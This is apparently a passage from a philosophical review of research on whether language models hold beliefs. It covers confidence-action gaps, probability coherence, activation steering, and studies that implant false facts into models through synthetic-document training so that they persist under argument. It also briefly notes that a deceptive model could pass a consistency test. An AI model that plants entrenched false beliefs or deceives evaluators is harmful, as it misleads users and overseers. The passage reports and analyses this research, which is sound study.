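Changing the stakes tests the many-projects condition, but only in a limited way. The prompts supply the aims, and the points are worth nothing to the model outside the prompt. This need not disqualify the result, since an instruction can play the same role as a desire. A more serious limitation is that a higher probability of kidney disease always favours screening the patient, and a higher probability that a player is a werewolf always favours voting her out. Changing the payoff changes only how high the probability must be before the model should say yes.

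Evans's man can use a single belief to keep food away from one person and serve it to another. An experimenter could try something similar in Werewolf by asking the model for advice on behalf of a villager who secretly wants the werewolves to win. The more likely Jamie is to be a werewolf, the less reason this villager has to vote against her. If the number inferred from the original questions also predicted this advice, that would be much better evidence that the model can use the same information to serve opposite desires.

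The mediation condition is mostly untested. Smolin and Wilder didn't change the model's other assumptions, for example by telling it that the screening test for kidney disease was useless. If told this, a model that used its estimate sensibly would stop recommending the test but keep accepting the same bets about the disease.

Each task is also a single decision, and longer tasks may be harder. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of language models playing a game with hidden information, found that the rate of illegal moves rose from 1.2% to 4.5% and then to 20% as games went on. It also found mismatches between the models' stated beliefs and their actions.

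Smolin and Wilder start from interpretationism and ask only whether attributing a belief helps an observer predict a model's answers. They don't claim to have identified an internal state, and they accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Their study therefore supports the behavioural version of Evans's test for the strongest models, over a narrow range of aims, and leaves the functional version mostly open.

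### Gaps between what models state and what they do

Other studies have found models acting against their own stated confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers first presented a fair coin and an imaginary market that put the probability of heads at 25% or 75%. A bettor should back heads at 25% and tails at 75%. All the models except Gemma consistently chose the right side, so most could do the basic reasoning.

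Pal and colleagues then tested models on real forecasting questions, such as whether any of three leading AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured a model's confidence, showed it the market's probability, and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model in any version of the test bet more than 79% of the time on the side its confidence favoured, and several bet on the other side more often than not. When told to be averse to large losses, most models placed bets that were further from the best ones for their stated confidence than not betting at all would have been.

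These bets are an imperfect test of the models' earlier opinions, because the market price is itself evidence. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 70% and then sees that the market gives it 90%. Based on its original opinion, it should bet against the event, but a sensible forecaster might decide that the other traders know something and revise her opinion. The models did bet fairly consistently, with a correlation of about 90% between the sides they chose under the two sets of instructions about risk. Their bets therefore seem to have depended on something stable, though not on the confidence that Pal and colleagues had measured.

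In a second test, a model could search for the answer to a trivia question if it was unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and measure, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In a third test, the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong. A model that acted on its confidence should keep its high-confidence answers and change the others more readily. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than the much smaller open models.

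Well-calibrated models did not always act consistently. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Across the tests, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17, compared with 0.51 between task success and consistency.

Studies of whether models decline to answer found a similar problem. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty but went on answering even when a prompt set heavy penalties for mistakes, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever after the reward has lost its value. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that when models answered without reasoning first, their stated confidence predicted whether they would decline to answer better than it predicted whether the answer was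 right. The two results are compatible, since a model might decline mainly when its confidence is lowest but do so far too rarely, and raising the penalty might hardly change that.

### Yamin and colleagues' test for unreported information

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' beliefs with their decisions without assuming the models' preferences. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed patients for heart disease or diabetes, or children who had a fever or wouldn't stop crying. In one conversation, a model gave a probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

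Suppose a model gives a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and diagnoses it in half of them. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses about the disease, the patients it diagnoses should be no more likely to have it than the rest. If they have it more often, the model's decisions reflect information that the stated probability left out. A cautious or reckless attitude to diagnosis can't explain this result, because it could change how many patients the model diagnoses but wouldn't help it pick out the sick ones.

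All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, though often by a small amount. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting who was sick by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other three models. Failures on some tasks were larger, such as a 22% reduction for DeepSeek-R1 on heart disease.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a higher stated probability moved a model towards actions that make more sense when the patient is sick. In nine combinations it clearly did, in six the evidence was compatible with a weaker version of the pattern, and in one, Llama on fever, it moved the model away from those actions. They prove that a model that passed both tests would behave indistinguishably from some nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs. Passing wouldn't show that the model had those beliefs, because a sufficiently sophisticated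 deceiver could also pass.

### Whether stated probabilities fit together

A set of beliefs can guide decisions and still break the rules of probability. Suppose that 40% of patients like this one smoke, and that the risk of disease is 30% for smokers and 10% for the rest. The overall risk must then be

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%.

When Yamin and colleagues asked models for all four figures in such cases, the figures were usually much less consistent with one another than those from a simple statistical program trained on the patients' true risks. No model was reliably the best, and models that did well in the decision tests did not always do well on this test.

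Smolin and Wilder cite a 2026 paper by Chacha Chen and colleagues, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, among the evidence that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability. For example, a model might give alternatives probabilities that don't add up to 1, or give the same statement a different probability when someone rewords it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that these failures are frequent when the questions come in separate conversations, but that stronger models are mostly consistent within a single conversation. Such consistency is weaker evidence of a stable belief, because the model can read its earlier answers and make the later ones agree. Without a stage of reasoning, the models were also poor at revising their probabilities in response to new evidence.

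*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break some logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones. But Evans's conditions don't require beliefs to obey these rules, and people's beliefs often don't. A woman may give inconsistent answers about the exact risk of poisoning and still use her belief that a food is dangerous for many purposes.

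### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. The strongest models that Pal and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Smolin and Wilder tested GPT-5.6 and found that weaker models were much less coherent. But model strength can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than far smaller models.

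The studies also count different things as failures. Suppose a model accepts the bet that gains 4 points only when it puts the probability above 50%, when the threshold should be 20%. It will turn down many bets that it ought to accept. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis could still predict its decisions perfectly, because the analysis learns the model's threshold from its behaviour. A comparison with the best possible bet, like the one Pal and colleagues made, would count against the model.

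Smolin and Wilder also treat a stated probability as a noisy reading of the belief, whereas the other two studies compare decisions with the stated figure itself. Two noisy readings of the same estimate provide more information than one, so a model's decision may carry information that its stated probability lacks. This may explain some of the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. When Smolin and Wilder replaced the stated probability with the number they had inferred from all 16 answers, capable models' decisions added little information about the truth, less than 5% on their measure.

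The prompts also differed. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer, whereas Pal and colleagues, in one of their methods, asked for only a single letter, T or F, and took the model's confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. Pal and colleagues suspect that poor measures of confidence explain part of the gap and the models' own instability explains the rest. They also doubt that a model must have one fixed confidence that it uses each time it acts. Smolin and Wilder's branches support this doubt, because a model's estimate depended partly on the reasoning it happened to write. The most direct way to see how much has changed would be to test newer models in Pal and colleagues' prediction market.

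### Facts that researchers implant by training

The studies of confidence provide little evidence about the mediation condition. Researchers get better evidence by giving a model new false information and observing what it does with it. A model that uses this information can't simply be repeating something correct from its original training.

Early researchers usually changed one association at a time, such as the city where a monument stands, by altering the parts of a model that seemed to store it. At first they mainly tested whether the model repeated the new fact, and later whether it drew simple conclusions from it. Repetition is a very weak test because a model could pass it with a single fixed response.

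Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, tested much more distant effects. They tried to implant in Llama 3.3 70B each of 24 false facts, which ranged from believable claims about recent news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They compared three methods. The first asserted the false fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 versions that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second edited the model's internal numbers directly, clause by clause. The third trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

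One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is about 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. None of these requests mentioned the baking temperature for cakes. Hotter ovens should wear out sooner, so the maintenance estimate would be higher if the model combined the false temperature with what it knew about ovens.

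The model often used the false facts in such tasks after training on documents or when the prompt asserted them, but direct editing mostly failed. Training and prompting were less effective with the most absurd facts in practical tasks such as writing code. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained to accept the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

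These results fit the mediation condition fairly well, but the training documents may have supplied some of the conclusions. Slocum and colleagues based the documents on a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true, including its implications. If one document said that bakeries replace their ovens often because of the heat, the model could have learned this without inferring it. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents worked much better than paraphrases of the same description. Variety might help a model connect a fact with others, or it might supply more ready-made conclusions. Training a model without any document that mentions wear on ovens, then asking it about the maintenance budget, would help to separate these explanations.

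Other researchers have looked for such connections in facts that a model already gets right. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) proposes treating a model's belief as structured if the model also answers questions about neighbouring facts consistently. This criterion is close to the mediation condition, although consistent answers might still come from separate rules.

### Whether an implanted fact should survive challenge

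Slocum and colleagues also challenged the false facts. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a passage based on the false fact, and they had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The model often abandoned false facts given in the prompt. It mostly kept those learned from the artificial documents, and it sometimes tried to persuade its opponent with supporting details from its training. The more absurd facts were easier to dislodge.

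*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a newer method that falls between these two, training a model on artificial documents so that it learns to treat facts in its prompt as true. This worked better than asserting the facts to an ordinary model, but the model still abandoned them when an opponent challenged it over several turns. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact were more resistant.

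These challenges help distinguish belief from playing along. An actor can reason from a false premise throughout a play, then drop it when someone asks what he really thinks. A model may treat a fact that appears only in its prompt the same way, even if it applies that fact to ovens, safety rules and budgets. However, a belief should also give way to good evidence, and the opponent in these debates was right. A model that defends the false temperature whatever anyone tells it therefore looks less like a believer in this respect. A useful test would compare how the model responds to equally strong arguments against an implanted fact and against a true fact it learned in ordinary training.

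The model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it. This is like Lewis's fragmented beliefs about Princeton. If the model used the false law for every calculation and the true one for every criticism, each would have a fairly wide role. If it recognized the true law only when a prompt asked for errors, that recognition would look more like a response to one kind of request than a belief.

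Slocum and colleagues also found that facts implanted through documents usually had internal representations similar to those of facts the model really knew, while facts from prompts did not. The most absurd facts remained distinguishable from known facts even after training. Similar representations are evidence that the model stores two facts in the same way, but researchers have to change a representation to show that it affects the model's behaviour.

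### Intervening on an internal state

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, made changes of this kind in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They gave a model two competing answers to a question, for example by asserting in the prompt that the capital of France is New York and then asking what the capital is. As the model wrote some reasoning before answering, the researchers tracked how strongly "Paris" and "New York" figured in its internal activity.

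To test whether an answer was present at a given point in the model, the researchers copied the activity there and inserted it into a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the activity for "x". If the model then mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. They repeated this across many points and layers and compared how often each answer appeared. The score is positive if the model's original answer was present more often than the rival, and negative if it was present less often.

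Asserting a false answer in the prompt lowered the models' scores on factual questions much more than mentioning it did. The median score was 0.45 for Gemma and 0.61 for Llama when the prompt suggested no false answer. The scores were 0.34 and 0.49 when the prompt mentioned the false answer without asserting it, for example by saying that New York is a city, and −0.35 and 0.21 when the prompt asserted it. Scores fell further when the prompt attributed the claim to an encyclopedia instead of an anonymous internet post.

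The researchers then took internal activity associated with the answer the model hadn't chosen and added it at intervals during the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. They counted an intervention as successful if it moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction, even if the model still gave its original answer. Between 66.7% and 85.4% of interventions succeeded, depending on the model, the task and the answer they strengthened, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

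This shows that the internal activity influences what the model does, which Smolin and Wilder's experiment can't show. But it isn't clear that the activity is a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to a prompt, and a representation of New York isn't true or false, whereas the belief that New York is the capital of France is false. That belief also differs from the belief that New York is larger than Paris, although both involve New York. Strengthening the representation might just make the city more prominent in the model's reasoning, much as repeatedly mentioning a restaurant might lead someone to choose it without changing what she believes about its food.

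The study's larger aim was to test one proposed indicator of consciousness by asking whether models could report on their own internal states. The researchers gave a model 30 examples in which a number from 1 to 3 rated how strongly an answer was present in its activity, without explaining what the numbers meant. On factual questions, the models then rated new cases correctly 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When the researchers injected activity for the rival answer into Gemma, it also gave that answer the highest rating more often, in 47% of cases, up from 17%. The researchers emphasize that this doesn't prove the models are conscious. For Evans's purposes, it is a small sign that one kind of internal activity can affect both a model's answers and its ratings.

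A stronger experiment would alter one state and predict its effects on many tasks. Smolin and Wilder's questions would suit this well. Suppose an investigator finds a state that seems to carry a model's estimate of a patient's risk of kidney disease, and changes the estimate from 8% to 25%. The model should now screen the patient at thresholds of 10% and 20%, where it would not have before. Its decisions at 5% and 33.3% should stay the same. When the equivalent costs and bets are included, exactly six of the 12 decisions that state the stakes should change.

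The investigator could add a bet that gains 1 point if the patient is healthy and loses 5 if he is sick. At a risk of 8%, this bet is worth 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52 points on average, so the model should accept it. At 25%, it is worth 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.50, so the model should decline. An alteration that only made the model more inclined to say yes would not make it switch from accepting to declining. The investigator could then tell the model that the screening test doesn't work. The model should stop recommending the test, whatever the threshold, but the altered estimate should still guide its bets.
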